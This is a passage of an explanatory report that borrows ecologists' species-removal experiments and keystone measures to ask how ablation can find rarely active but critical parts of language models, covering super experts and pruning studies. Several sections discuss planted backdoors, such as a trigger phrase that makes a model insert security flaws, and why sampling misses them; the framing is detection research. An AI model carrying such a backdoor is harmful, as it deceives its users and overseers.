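# Using lessons from species-removal experiments to find rarely active but critical parts of neural networks

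## What did ecologists learn by removing species, and why ask the same of neural networks?

In a removal experiment, ecologists take one species out of a natural community, keep it out, and compare what happens there with what happens in a similar patch they leave alone. Seashore experiments made the method famous in the 1960s, and ecologists have since used it in lakes, rivers, grasslands and deserts. Their best-known result is that a species' abundance is a poor guide to its importance. Some species, called keystone species, make up only a small share of the living matter in a place yet keep the rest of the community as it is.

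Researchers run similar experiments on artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, by switching off one part of a network and looking for changes in its output. Parts that are almost never active on ordinary inputs are hard to find this way, even when some behaviour depends on them, such as a response that appears only after a particular phrase. Ecologists have spent half a century learning how to find species whose importance is out of proportion to their numbers, and how such searches go wrong. Applying their methods to networks relies on inference, because results about mussels and otters do not by themselves establish anything about language models.

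### The starfish at Mukkaw Bay

When Robert Paine joined the University of Washington in 1962, most ecologists used competition to explain which species made up a community. Similar species could live side by side because each used slightly different food or habitat, according to *Robert T. Paine*, a memoir by Power, Estes and colleagues (2018) for the US National Academy of Sciences. Paine suspected that predators also affected which species lived together. Space is the scarce resource on a rocky shore, and Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, proposed that local diversity depends on how well predators stop any one species from taking all the space.

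From June 1963, Paine kept a strip of shore at Mukkaw Bay, Washington State, free of its top predator, the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*. The strip was about eight metres long and two metres in vertical extent. He pried the starfish off with a crowbar and threw them into the sea. He left the starfish in place on an adjacent stretch as a control. At irregular intervals, he surveyed lines across both areas and recorded the number and density of the larger invertebrates and the seaweeds.

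The control area looked the same throughout. On the strip cleared of starfish, acorn barnacles settled first, and by September they covered 60 to 80 per cent of the space. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and goose barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the seaweeds were disappearing for lack of space, and the chitons and larger limpets, which graze on rock, had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to eight. Some of the animals that declined were ones the starfish never ate, so nobody could have predicted their decline from its diet. A sponge and the sea slug that feeds on it were displaced, and anemones became scarcer.

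The strip was still changing when Paine published. His follow-up, *Intertidal community structure* (1974), reported that the mussels had advanced 0.85 metres down the shore in five years, while those at two adjacent control sites had not moved. The advancing mussels now kept more than 25 species of invertebrates and algae off the rock. Paine stopped removing starfish after five years, but the mussels stayed because, as Power and colleagues note, they had grown too large for the starfish to eat.

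Paine's 1966 experiment was weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker (2012), in *The keystone species concept*, point out that it had no replicates and that Paine excluded no other species. The second gap matters more here, because without clearing a neighbouring strip of limpets, for example, Paine could show that the starfish mattered but not that it mattered unusually. He could partly answer this objection, since diversity fell even though predatory snails became 10 to 20 times denser on the cleared strip, but the snails probably slowed the mussels down. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, report that he later called the paper "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". He also went on to repeat the removal for 25 years on nearby Tatoosh Island, with a more dramatic result, according to University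 of Washington Magazine's *Tiny island off Washington coast is a land of discovery*.

Another caveat is that Paine's fall from 15 species to eight covers only organisms attached directly to the rock. A thick mussel bed also houses many small animals, which live on the shells, between them and in the mud below. Lafferty and Suchanek put the whole community on Tatoosh at about 45 species where starfish are present and at more than 300 where mussels have taken over. Removing starfish therefore roughly halves diversity on Paine's count but raises it more than sixfold when the whole community is counted. Paine knew this and had restricted his claim accordingly, but only about one per cent of the papers that cite him mention the restriction. The impact of a species depends on which outcome the investigator picks, and the same will hold for a part of a network.

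### The word "keystone" and the dispute over it

Paine introduced the term "keystone species" in a three-page note in 1969, borrowing it from the wedge-shaped stone that holds up an arch. He distinguished a species' influence from its bulk in the food web, writing that the populations he had in mind "may be unimportant as energy transformers" (quoted in Cottee-Jones and Whittaker). Later evidence has weakened his other example, in which he suggested that a large snail, the triton, had protected the Great Barrier Reef by eating coral-eating starfish. A triton eats only about one of those starfish a week, and outbreaks continued after Australia protected the snails.

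The term "keystone species" spread much faster than removal experiments did. Mills, Soulé and Doak (1993), in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation*, sorted its uses into five kinds: predators, prey, host plants, pollinators and seed dispersers, and species such as beavers that alter the habitat. Removing a keystone could lower or raise diversity, depending on its kind, so the label did not indicate which to expect. Ecologists also had no operational test for identifying a keystone. The term suggested a permanent property, but a species' role depends on the setting and on which other species are present. Removing several ordinary species together might do as much damage as removing one keystone. Mills and colleagues wanted ecologists to drop the label and measure the strength of interactions between species.

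They also questioned whether a few species matter a great deal and most hardly at all, as "keystone" implies. The answer affects any search for the important ones. In 1993 only one study had looked at how the strength of species' effects is distributed, Paine's own work on seven seashore grazers, two of which strongly affected the brown algae they ate. That result could equally mean that a few species are strong among many weak ones or that more than a quarter of species are strong.

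Conservation agencies still wanted to use the keystone concept. In December 1994 Hal Mooney and Jane Lubchenco called a four-day meeting in Hilo, Hawaii, as part of a United Nations biodiversity assessment, and Paine and Mills both came. Power and Mills (1995), in *The Keystone cops meet in Hilo*, report that the participants wanted to agree on a definition and to find traits that would identify a keystone species before anyone removed it. They agreed on a definition but declined to set numerical thresholds. Power was sceptical that such traits could be found, because the strength of a species' effects varies so much with circumstances.

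*Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues, 1996) defines a keystone as a species whose effect on its community or ecosystem is "large, and disproportionately large relative to its abundance". Abundance here usually means share of biomass, and the species need not be a predator. Giant kelp meets the first condition but not the second. It supplies much of the living matter and physical structure of a kelp forest, so losing it would change almost everything, but by about as much as its biomass would suggest. Power and colleagues call such species dominant. The Mukkaw Bay starfish meets both conditions, since it has a large effect but makes up only a small fraction of the biomass on its shore. A cold virus that made wildebeest sneeze would fail the first condition, because its effect might be far out of proportion to its minute biomass and still be very small. A distemper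 virus that killed lions could qualify. Power and colleagues acknowledge that these classifications were "educated guesses" and not measurements.

Cottee-Jones and Whittaker object that almost any species has a tiny biomass compared with its whole community, so nearly every top predator's effect counts as disproportionate. Requiring a large total effect only partly answers this objection, because nobody has settled how large it must be. The term is still used loosely, and a search through more than 50 years of publications found 230 species with the label in 157 studies, according to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'*. Mills came to accept the term after Hilo and told University of Washington Magazine that "it's a brilliant metaphor, and it's right".

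Both conditions matter even more for neural networks than for ecosystems. If a part of a network is active on one input in a million, almost any effect it has will be very large relative to its activity.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and predicts the next token. Inside, each token is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers works on that list in order, and each layer adds its output to what is already there, so that the list becomes a running sum:

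final sum = initial numbers for the token + output of layer 1 + … + output of the last layer

The model computes its prediction from the final sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The layers contain attention heads and neurons. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, it can carry a name forward to where the name should appear again. A neuron computes one number from the running sum, then adds its own fixed pattern back in, scaled by that number. Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, replace a single large block of neurons with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small router selects a few experts to run for each token.

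A concept that a network uses may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also work with learned features. These are patterns of activity that a separately trained network, usually a sparse autoencoder, extracts so that only a few are active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description of its computation as those features do. This weakens the case for preferring features, and a search for rarely active parts can reasonably start with either. In this report, "component" means any part that a researcher can switch off alone, whether a head, neuron, expert or feature.

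Researchers switch a component off, or ablate it, by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and then running the network again. This directly changes one term in the sum. It can also change everything in later layers that takes the sum as input, much as the anemones declined after the starfish were removed, even though starfish didn't eat them.

Ablation can have very specific effects. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) cites an experiment in which Hilton and colleagues ablated features in a game-playing network, making it blind to one enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. In another, Bau and colleagues ablated neurons in an image generator to remove trees or windows from its pictures.

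A trigger is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour that is otherwise absent. A backdoor is a triggered behaviour that somebody planted during training. For example, a model might write sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw.

### Could an almost silent component matter?

The architecture of a neural network allows a component to be rarely active but critical. Each component adds one term to a sum, and that term can be zero on nearly every token but large on a few. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks contain such components.

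Ordinary inspection would probably miss a neuron that is critical but rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in a million, scattered at random, a researcher who records every neuron over 100,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it active, and may well conclude that it is dead. A sample of ten million tokens would include about ten on which it is active. But if the researcher then ablates the neuron and averages the damage over the whole sample, the result is only a millionth of the average damage on those ten tokens. Even a severe error would be negligible next to the effect of ablating a frequently active neuron. A backdoor is even harder to find, because its trigger may be a phrase that appears in no ordinary text, in which case even a very large sample of ordinary text would not activate it.

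Power and colleagues warn against the equivalent mistake in ecology, which is to judge a prey species unimportant because it is rare in a predator's diet. It may be rare there only because the predator has already eaten nearly all of it. Such prey may rebound dramatically once the predator is gone, and watching the predator feed would not reveal this.

The starfish is an imperfect analogy for a silent component because, although it makes up little of the biomass, it feeds routinely and is easy to see at low tide. Some tropical plants are a closer analogy. Power and colleagues suggest that a plant may be a keystone if it flowers or fruits when other food is scarce, since pollinators or seed-dispersing animals then depend on it. An observer who visited only when food was plentiful would miss the plant's importance.

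### Where the comparison already breaks

Paine had one strip of shore and could not restore it once the mussels had grown too large for the starfish to eat. A researcher can copy a neural network exactly, ablate one component in the copy, run the same inputs through both versions, and then restore the component and try the next. The control is the same network with the component intact, whereas Paine had to use a neighbouring stretch of rock. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists further advantages: a researcher can record every neuron on as many inputs as desired, return later to the same unchanged neurons, and share the identical network with colleagues. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, makes the same case but warns that researchers with perfect recordings of a network can still fail to explain how it works. Recordings also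 cover only the inputs that researchers thought to run, so they can miss what a rarely active component does. The main difficulty is therefore choosing the inputs, rather than removing the component, which was the laborious step for Paine.

The other difference is how the two systems came about. A learning algorithm sets a network's connections so that, as Lindsay describes it, the whole network can perform a task. No comparable process fitted the species of Mukkaw Bay to a common goal. Network researchers can therefore measure the effect of a removal against the training objective, while ecologists must choose between counting species on the rock and counting everything in the mussel bed. But the training objective can mislead, because a behaviour that appears once in ten million inputs barely affects the average that training improves, however much harm it could do.

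A rarely active component may have become useful during training for some rare kind of text, or somebody may have planted the behaviour it serves. It may also be a leftover from training with no function. A researcher cannot tell which from low activity alone.

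## How can a component's impact be measured separately from its activity?

Ecologists separate a species' impact from its abundance by measuring both and dividing one by the other. Power and colleagues call the result community importance, or CI. For a species that an experimenter removes entirely,

CI = [(t_N − t_D) / t_N] / p

The letter t stands for any measurable trait of the community, such as its number of species or the rate at which its plants grow. The trait's value is t_N in the intact community and t_D after the species is removed. The share p is the species' abundance before removal, usually its biomass divided by the biomass of all the other species.

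If a grass weighs 40 per cent as much as all the other species in a meadow together, and plant growth falls by 40 per cent without it, its CI is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, which means its impact is in proportion to its weight. If a predator weighs 1 per cent as much as the rest of its community, and removing it cuts the number of species by 30 per cent, its CI is 30. CI is negative when the measured trait rises after the removal, so ecologists use its absolute value when they search for keystones.

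Power and colleagues define CI more generally as a derivative, (1/t)(dt/dp), the proportional change in the trait t per unit change in the species' abundance p. The effects of small changes in abundance are hard to measure in the field, so experimenters usually remove the species entirely. The definition includes effects that pass through other species, so an experiment has to last long enough for those to appear.

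In these terms, a keystone's effect is disproportionate if the absolute value of its CI is much greater than 1, and large if the formula gives a large value before dividing by p. The wildebeest cold virus could meet only the first condition. If it makes up a hundred-millionth of the biomass and changes the community by a millionth, its CI is 100, higher than the predator's, but nobody could detect its effect. Power and colleagues wanted the total effect to be distinguishable from the noise of a natural system and to change that system profoundly. They expected the right thresholds for both conditions to vary with the trait.

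### Per individual, per kilogram or in total

In 1992 Paine published his measurements of the seven seashore grazers, using a different ratio that ecologists now call Paine's index. It divides by the number of consumers, n, and takes the prey's abundance without the consumer as its baseline:

Paine's index = [(t_N − t_D) / t_D] / n

Here t is always the abundance of a prey species. Paine also worked in simpler surroundings than CI assumes. He stocked each experimental arena with a known number of one kind of grazer and measured the effect on young kelp after eight months. Most of the seven kinds had weak or positive effects per individual, and a few had strong effects. Power and colleagues cite two other field studies with the same pattern, one of praying mantises in an old field and one of birds, fish and invertebrates that hunt in mudflats and mussel beds.

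Paine's index has a precise meaning only under certain assumptions, which Novak and Wootton (2010), in *Using experimental indices to quantify the strength of species interactions*, set out. Suppose the prey, x, grows at rate r towards a ceiling K, and each of n predators attacks it at rate a:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K) − a x n

Without predators, the prey population settles at K, and with them it settles at K(1 − a n/r). Putting both values into Paine's index gives −a/r. The index divides the predator's attack rate by the prey's growth rate, so the same predator appears weaker when its prey grows back quickly. The derivation assumes that the prey population has settled and that no third species interferes.

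The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Suppose a grazer keeps an alga at 10 plants where 100 would otherwise grow. Before the division by n or p, Paine's index gives (10 − 100)/100 = −0.9, while CI gives (10 − 100)/10 = −9. If the grazer instead raises the alga from 10 plants to 100, Paine's index gives +9 and CI gives +0.9. Paine's index thus inflates positive effects and CI inflates negative ones.

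*Quantifying variation in the strengths of species interactions* (Berlow, Navarrete and colleagues, 1999) compared four measures on simulated and published data and found this kind of asymmetry in two of them. The choice of measure also affected which interactions looked most important. Raw differences give more weight to abundant prey, and proportional differences give more weight to very rare prey. For example, if a predator cuts one species from 1,000 animals to 800 and another from 10 to one, the first loss is larger as a raw number (200 against nine) and the second is larger as a proportion (90 per cent against 20).

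Dividing a keystone predator's total effect by the number of predators can also be misleading, because the total may stay the same over a wide range of densities. If ten starfish keep a shore clear of mussels as well as 100 do, the effect per starfish is ten times larger on the shore with ten, although the two shores look alike.

A study of Californian kelp forests shows how much a ranking of species by effect per individual can differ from a ranking by total impact. Sala and Graham (2002), in *Community-wide distribution of predator–prey interaction strength in kelp forests*, put eight kinds of grazer in tanks with microscopic young kelp and counted the surviving kelp for three weeks. They used body mass to predict the effects of 37 more species, then multiplied each species' effect per individual by its density in the field. The large snail *Lithopoma undosum* had the strongest effect per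 individual, removing about 1.5 per cent of the young kelp on a square metre each day. The predicted figure for the much smaller snail *Tegula eiseni* was 0.9 per cent. But a square metre of kelp forest holds about 22 of the small snails and fewer than one of the large ones, so the small species has about 70 times the total impact.

In the same study, which of two sea urchin species has the greater impact depends on whether it is measured per animal or per kilogram. One red urchin removes slightly more young kelp than one purple urchin, but a kilogram of purple urchins removes 24.8 per cent of the young kelp a day and a kilogram of red urchins removes 11.8 per cent, because purple urchins weigh less.

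Sala and Graham also disputed the pattern of a few strong effects among many weak ones. They found two clusters of roughly equal size, with tiny crustaceans in the weak group and snails and urchins in the strong one. Their challenge is weaker than it looks because they estimated most of their values from a curve fitted to eight species rather than measuring them.

Even where a few interactions are strong and most are weak, that pattern does not identify the important species. *Interaction strengths in food webs* (Berlow, Neutel and colleagues, 2004) lists eleven quantities that ecologists have called interaction strength, from the weight of prey a predator eats to the number of extinctions that follow a removal. Many of these measures produce the same pattern, but the species that are strong under one may not be strong under another. Berlow and colleagues add that the pattern can arise by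 chance, because multiplying many independent random quantities produces a skewed distribution. So if a few of a neural network's components rank far above the rest, that gap alone is not evidence that they are keystones.

### From species to components

Applying CI to a neural network is an analogy, and the ecologists' definitions leave open what each symbol should represent in a network. The outcome t could be the network's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. It could also measure one skill, such as the share of arithmetic problems the network answers correctly, or one rare behaviour, such as how often the network inserts a security flaw when a trigger is present.

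These outcomes do not give comparable numbers. When an ablation does damage, loss rises, so CI is negative and the numerator has no lower limit. Accuracy falls, so CI is positive and the numerator cannot exceed 1. If the component suppresses a behaviour that the intact network never shows, t_N is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the raw change is the better figure to report.

The raw change in loss is useful in any case. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, so a rise in loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability before ablation to the probability after it. Ecologists use a similar log ratio of prey abundances, which avoids the asymmetry of the other two indices.

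The share p is harder to translate, because a component has no biomass. Instead, p could be the component's share of the number of components, how often it is active, or the size of its output.

Counting components gives each one the same share, 1/N in a layer of N, so it does not measure activity. That share also shrinks as networks grow, which raises CI even if the total effect stays the same. Shares and numbers can move in opposite directions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged.

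Firing frequency is the proportion of tokens on which a component is active, and it comes closest to the everyday sense of "rarely active". For an expert it is easy to count, since the router either picks the expert or does not. A neuron usually has some small output, so the researcher must choose a fixed size of output that counts as active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in one open model exert most of their influence in the highest and lowest 3 per cent of their own activation values. Those percentiles would be a poor cut-off for measuring p, because every neuron would then be active 6 per cent of the time by construction.

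Output size resembles biomass more closely. A researcher can add up the sizes of a neuron's contributions to the running sum across all tokens, then divide by the total for all neurons in the layer. But a large contribution may have little effect if later layers don't use it or another component cancels it. Berlow and colleagues similarly warn that in food webs, a large flow of energy from prey to predator does not reliably predict a large effect on the prey's numbers.

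An invented example shows how much the choice of share matters. One of a layer's 200 experts runs on only one token in 2,000, but its outputs are so large that they make up 5 per cent of the layer's total output size. Ablating it raises average loss from 1.000 to 1.005, a proportional change of −0.005 whether the researcher uses its share of tokens or its share of output size.

| Meaning of p | Value of p | CI | Verdict |
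|---|---|---|---|
| Count of components | 1/200 = 0.005 | −1 | Impact in proportion to its share |
| Firing frequency | 1/2,000 = 0.0005 | −10 | Impact far above its share |
| Output size | 0.05 | −0.1 | Impact far below its share |

This expert is a candidate keystone only when abundance is measured by firing frequency, and even that result needs care because firing frequencies are not true shares. If the router picks eight experts for every token, the frequencies of the 200 experts add up to eight instead of one. Dividing each frequency by eight corrects this and changes the CI from −10 to −80. In ecology, a benchmark of 1 marks an impact in proportion to abundance, but it has no fixed meaning here until the shares add up to one.

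### What happens as the share approaches zero

A tiny p does not have to produce a meaningless ratio. Suppose that a component's output is exactly zero except when it is active, and that the researcher ablates it by setting the output to zero. Nothing changes on text where the component is silent. The total rise in average loss is then the firing frequency, f, multiplied by the average damage per activation, d. If p is also the firing frequency, f cancels:

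CI = −(f × d / t_N) / f = −d / t_N

In the example, removing the expert adds 0.005 / 0.0005 = 10 times the normal loss per token each time it would have run. CI therefore measures how much worse the network does on inputs where the component would have run, however rare those inputs are.

Dividing the effect of ablation by the component's activity works only if both are measured on the same text. A researcher looking for a backdoor would measure the behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger and the component's activity on ordinary text. Suppose ablation cuts the rate of inserted flaws on triggered prompts from 98 per cent to 2 per cent, a proportional change of about 0.98. CI is then about 980,000 if the component is active on one ordinary token in a million, and about 980 million if it is active on one in a billion, even though the behaviour depends on the component equally in both cases.

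If the component is never active in the sample, the measured p is zero and CI is undefined, but the researcher can still set an upper limit on p. When an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true frequency is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After ten million tokens without activity, p is probably below three in ten million, and CI in this example is probably above three million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real limit is looser.

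Dividing by a small share also magnifies sampling error. Suppose a network shows some behaviour in 20 of 1,000 sampled answers before an ablation and in 23 of 1,000 afterwards. Sampling error alone could easily produce that difference. Yet with p at one in a million, this 15 per cent change gives a CI of −150,000 for a component that may do nothing. A search that ranked components by CI alone would fill the top of its list with components like this.

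Novak and Wootton describe the same problem with predators, where a very small denominator produces a very large strength per individual. To compare predators of one prey species, they suggest multiplying the strength per individual by the predator's abundance, provided the prey starts at the same density each time. This roughly recovers the total effect. For a network, researchers should report the total effect with the ratio, the value of p, and the number of times the component was active in the sample. A high CI based on two activations needs more inputs before it counts as a finding.

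The ecologists' second condition, that an effect must stand out from natural noise, also needs adjusting. A researcher can run identical inputs through the intact and ablated networks and detect a change of one part in a million, so detectability is too weak a test. The threshold must depend on how much the outcome matters. For a security flaw, it might be a few successes in a thousand triggered prompts.

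### What counts as one component?

All these measures assume that the investigator knows what to remove. Ecologists usually want to remove one species, but a fence that keeps out one species of seed-eating rodent may also keep out others. If the vegetation then changes, nobody can tell whether a single keystone species or a group of similar species had maintained it. Power and colleagues accept "keystone guild" as a provisional label for such a group. Practical limits have often kept researchers from working with single species. The mudflat study could manipulate shorebirds only as a group, and the mantis study recorded prey by order or family instead of by species.

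A network researcher can ablate exactly the intended unit, but has to decide whether that unit has only one function. If a neuron has several unrelated functions, its measured impact mixes the effects of all of them, and its activity is their total. Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying learned features for this reason.

Evidence from October 2026 makes neurons look more usable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 per cent have two related ones. A neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two units, and ablating it removes both. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation the researcher includes and on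 what qualifies as "one thing".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. It reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in text about who wrote one of the Gospels and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at what activates it, but its output is the same in both.

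Neither result means that one behaviour depends on one neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Researchers who ablate neurons one at a time could therefore measure a low impact for each, even when the group is critical. They could ablate whole experts instead, but an expert contains many neurons, so its count-based CI is not comparable with a neuron's.

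A search restricted to rarely active neurons could also miss a frequently active neuron that has a rare second role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second role concerning tornadoes. Its firing frequency would include its activity whenever Colorado came up, so it might not count as rarely active. Researchers could avoid this error by measuring activity separately for each role, but they would first need inputs that bring out the rare one.

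## Does activity predict importance in neural networks?

Engineers have often tested whether activity predicts importance, because they want to make mixture-of-experts models smaller. Such a model has to hold every expert in memory, including those its router rarely picks. The simplest way to shrink it is frequency pruning, which means running sample text through the model, counting the tokens each expert processes, and deleting the experts with the lowest counts. *PRIME* (2026) reports that 24.5 per cent of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, had near-zero use on the paper's sample text.

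If frequency of use predicts impact, deleting rarely used experts should barely affect performance, and the effect is often small. *FN-Prune* (2026), summarising earlier work, concludes that frequency predicts damage well enough for quality to decline smoothly while engineers remove a moderate share of experts. But *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that deleting the least active quarter of experts in another open model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, lowered results on mathematical benchmarks by more than 10 per cent, even though activity was also counted on mathematical problems. The paper attributes the loss to specialised skills held by rarely used experts. The same result would appear, however, if deleting just one or two of those experts caused nearly all the damage.

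### Three experts out of 6,144

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies experts whose removal can do that much damage and calls them super experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, 128 in each of its 48 layers, and three are super experts: numbers 68, 92 and 82, which are in layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The researchers made the model skip these three whenever the router picked them, and its average score on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 70.22 to 55.00. The largest drop was on school-level maths problems, from 89.61 to 42.38.

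Removing three experts at random gave an average score of 70.36 over five runs. Removing three random experts from the same layers as the super experts gave 70.21, so the early layers are not sensitive to losing experts in general. Removing super experts also lowered scores in other models. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 67.84 to 49.38 without one of its 256 experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 60.27 to 43.90 without two of its 1,782.

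The damage was far greater in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 has 15,677 experts, and removing ten super experts cut its average score from 75.64 to 1.81, while removing ten at random left it at 75.53. When Su and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in its reasoning mode on a harder set of tests, removing the three super experts cut its average from 69.37 to 4.02. Without them, the model repeated itself in nearly every answer to maths problems until it reached the length limit.

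How severe the damage appears also depends on the outcome measured. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which alone suggests moderate damage, but its scores on two competition maths tests dropped to zero. The nine tests on Qwen probably understate the damage too, because most are multiple-choice and guessing alone earns between 25 and 50 per cent on those.

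### How a super expert works

Su and colleagues identify super experts by the size of their largest output. An expert qualifies if that output is in the top 0.5 per cent for the model, exceeds a tenth of the overall maximum, and occurs in one of the layers where very large values build up in the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the three largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430. The fourth is 63.5, and 99.5 per cent of experts never exceed about 7.

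These outputs occur on the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for that token. Expert 68 writes a very large value into the token's residual stream, which is the running sum of layer outputs, and experts 92 and 82 amplify it in the next two layers. The value persists through almost all the remaining layers, where it causes attention heads to direct most of their attention to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

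A sink is useful because an ordinary attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens it can see, even when none is relevant. Attention given to an uninformative first token does little harm. When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts, the very large values vanished and about 90 per cent of the attention on the first token moved to the rest of the text.

Developers do not intend this arrangement. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), it forms even though training penalises uneven use of experts. The developers of the LongCat-Flash model added further penalties to suppress the sinks and the large values.

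### Pruning the least-used experts

Su and colleagues chose experts by output size, so their experiment does not show that frequency is a bad guide to importance. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that. It used eight versions of a later release of Qwen3-30B-A3B. One was the unadapted model, and the other seven were adapted, without changing the weights, to label online comments as toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. One of the seven had a rewritten instruction. Three used prompt tuning, which put 100, 200 or 500 learned vectors in front of the text, and three used prefix tuning, which fed the same numbers of learned vectors to the attention heads in every layer.

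For each version, they counted how often the router used each expert on 500 comments. They then removed the least-used half or three quarters of the experts in each layer and scored the model on 2,000 other comments. Total failure still gives a score of 0.330, because a blank answer is correct for the third of the comments that deserve no label.

If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would process one token in 16. The three super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times that share, or roughly one token in 160 to one in 12. Frequency pruning therefore tends to remove them. It removed all three in five of the 16 tests on Qwen, and in all five the model gave no readable answers.

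Aleksandrov and colleagues then ran a rescue control on two of the versions that had collapsed. They removed the same number of experts, which accounted for almost exactly the same share of the routing, but kept the super experts.

| Version of Qwen | Super experts in the original mask | Intact | Least-used half removed | Same number removed, super experts spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 200 vectors | 2 | 0.816 | 0.330 | 0.803 |
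| Prefix tuning, 500 vectors | 3 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0.768 |

The rescue masks deleted about 3,000 experts, half the model, and worsened performance by 0.013 and 0.037. Low use therefore predicted low impact well for about 3,000 experts but failed disastrously for two or three. This would explain why performance often declines smoothly when engineers prune experts by frequency of use, but sometimes collapses. The damage to DeepSeek-V2-Lite could still have either explanation, since that model has two super experts of its own.

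Of the three super experts, the mask in the first row of the table removed only 68 and 92. The unadapted model lost the same two when Aleksandrov and colleagues removed half its experts, yet all its answers stayed readable. Losing two super experts therefore breaks some versions but not others. Removing all three and nothing else had a more consistent effect. Seven of the eight versions dropped to the score for total failure, and the eighth fell from 0.833 to 0.409.

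On the comments, these three experts together received at most about 0.06 per cent of the router's calls to experts. If their share was similar on the nine tests that Su's team ran, a rough calculation from the 22 per cent fall in the average score gives them a community importance above 300 on the ecologists' scale, which clearly makes them keystones by frequency of use.

Super experts are active in every text, though only on a few tokens. In all 232 chat inputs that Aleksandrov and colleagues checked, the super experts of the unadapted Qwen model peaked on the same early token. Anyone who recorded their outputs on a single sentence would therefore notice them.

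### Where the dependence disappears

The same team repeated the tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts. Two of its experts have outputs far more extreme than any in Qwen, peaking at about 43,000 and 53,000. Each also receives about three times as many tokens as it would under uniform routing, so frequency pruning never removed both.

Removing the two directly did little harm. The unadapted model's score rose from 0.631 to 0.660, and the largest fall in any version was from 0.784 to 0.726. This is probably because every attention head in gpt-oss has a learned option to attend to no token, which can absorb surplus attention without a sink. After the removal, the share of attention on the first token fell from 12.5 to 1.1 per cent in the layers that use it, and nearly half of the lost attention went to the no-token option. Aleksandrov and colleagues limit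 the finding to this task and this kind of text.

Frequency pruning still damaged gpt-oss. In the version with 100 learned vectors, removing the least-used half of the experts made 42 per cent of the answers unreadable, even though the removed experts included neither of the two extreme ones and accounted for only 12 per cent of the routing. So some of the other little-used experts mattered, individually or together, but nobody has yet identified which.

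Adaptation can also remove a model's dependence on its super experts. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained two prefix-tuned versions of Qwen that differed only in learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. Both scored 0.807. One collapsed without its super experts. In the other, the peak outputs of all three super experts had shrunk below 1, and removing those experts lowered the score only to 0.803. Two more runs at this version's learning rate kept the large outputs, so the learning rate alone does not determine whether they shrink. The version that no longer needed its super experts had also become very bad at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 275 against 6.97 for the unadapted model.

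Mills and colleagues objected that a keystone species' role depends on its setting, and the same objection applies here. A list of critical experts made on the original model can be wrong after the model is adapted, even if the adaptation changes no weights.

### "Keystone neurons" that are always active

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) already use the term "keystone neurons" in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, but for neurons that are strongly active on every kind of task rather than for rarely active ones. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a sum written in Chinese. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the whole reply and kept the neurons that ranked near the top on all four. Then they set more and more of these neurons to zero, starting with the highest-ranked.

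Disabling 90 neurons, 0.0072 per cent of the total, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, reduced its scores on four benchmarks from 0.713, 0.496, 0.792 and 0.532 to zero. Guessing on the first benchmark would score about 0.25, so a zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not merely lost knowledge.

Ji and colleagues ran several controls:

- Zeroing the same number of random neurons barely changed the scores, whether they came from the whole network or from a single type of module.
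- Zeroing neurons with unusually large weights did real harm, cutting the maths score from 0.496 to 0.295, but the model still worked.
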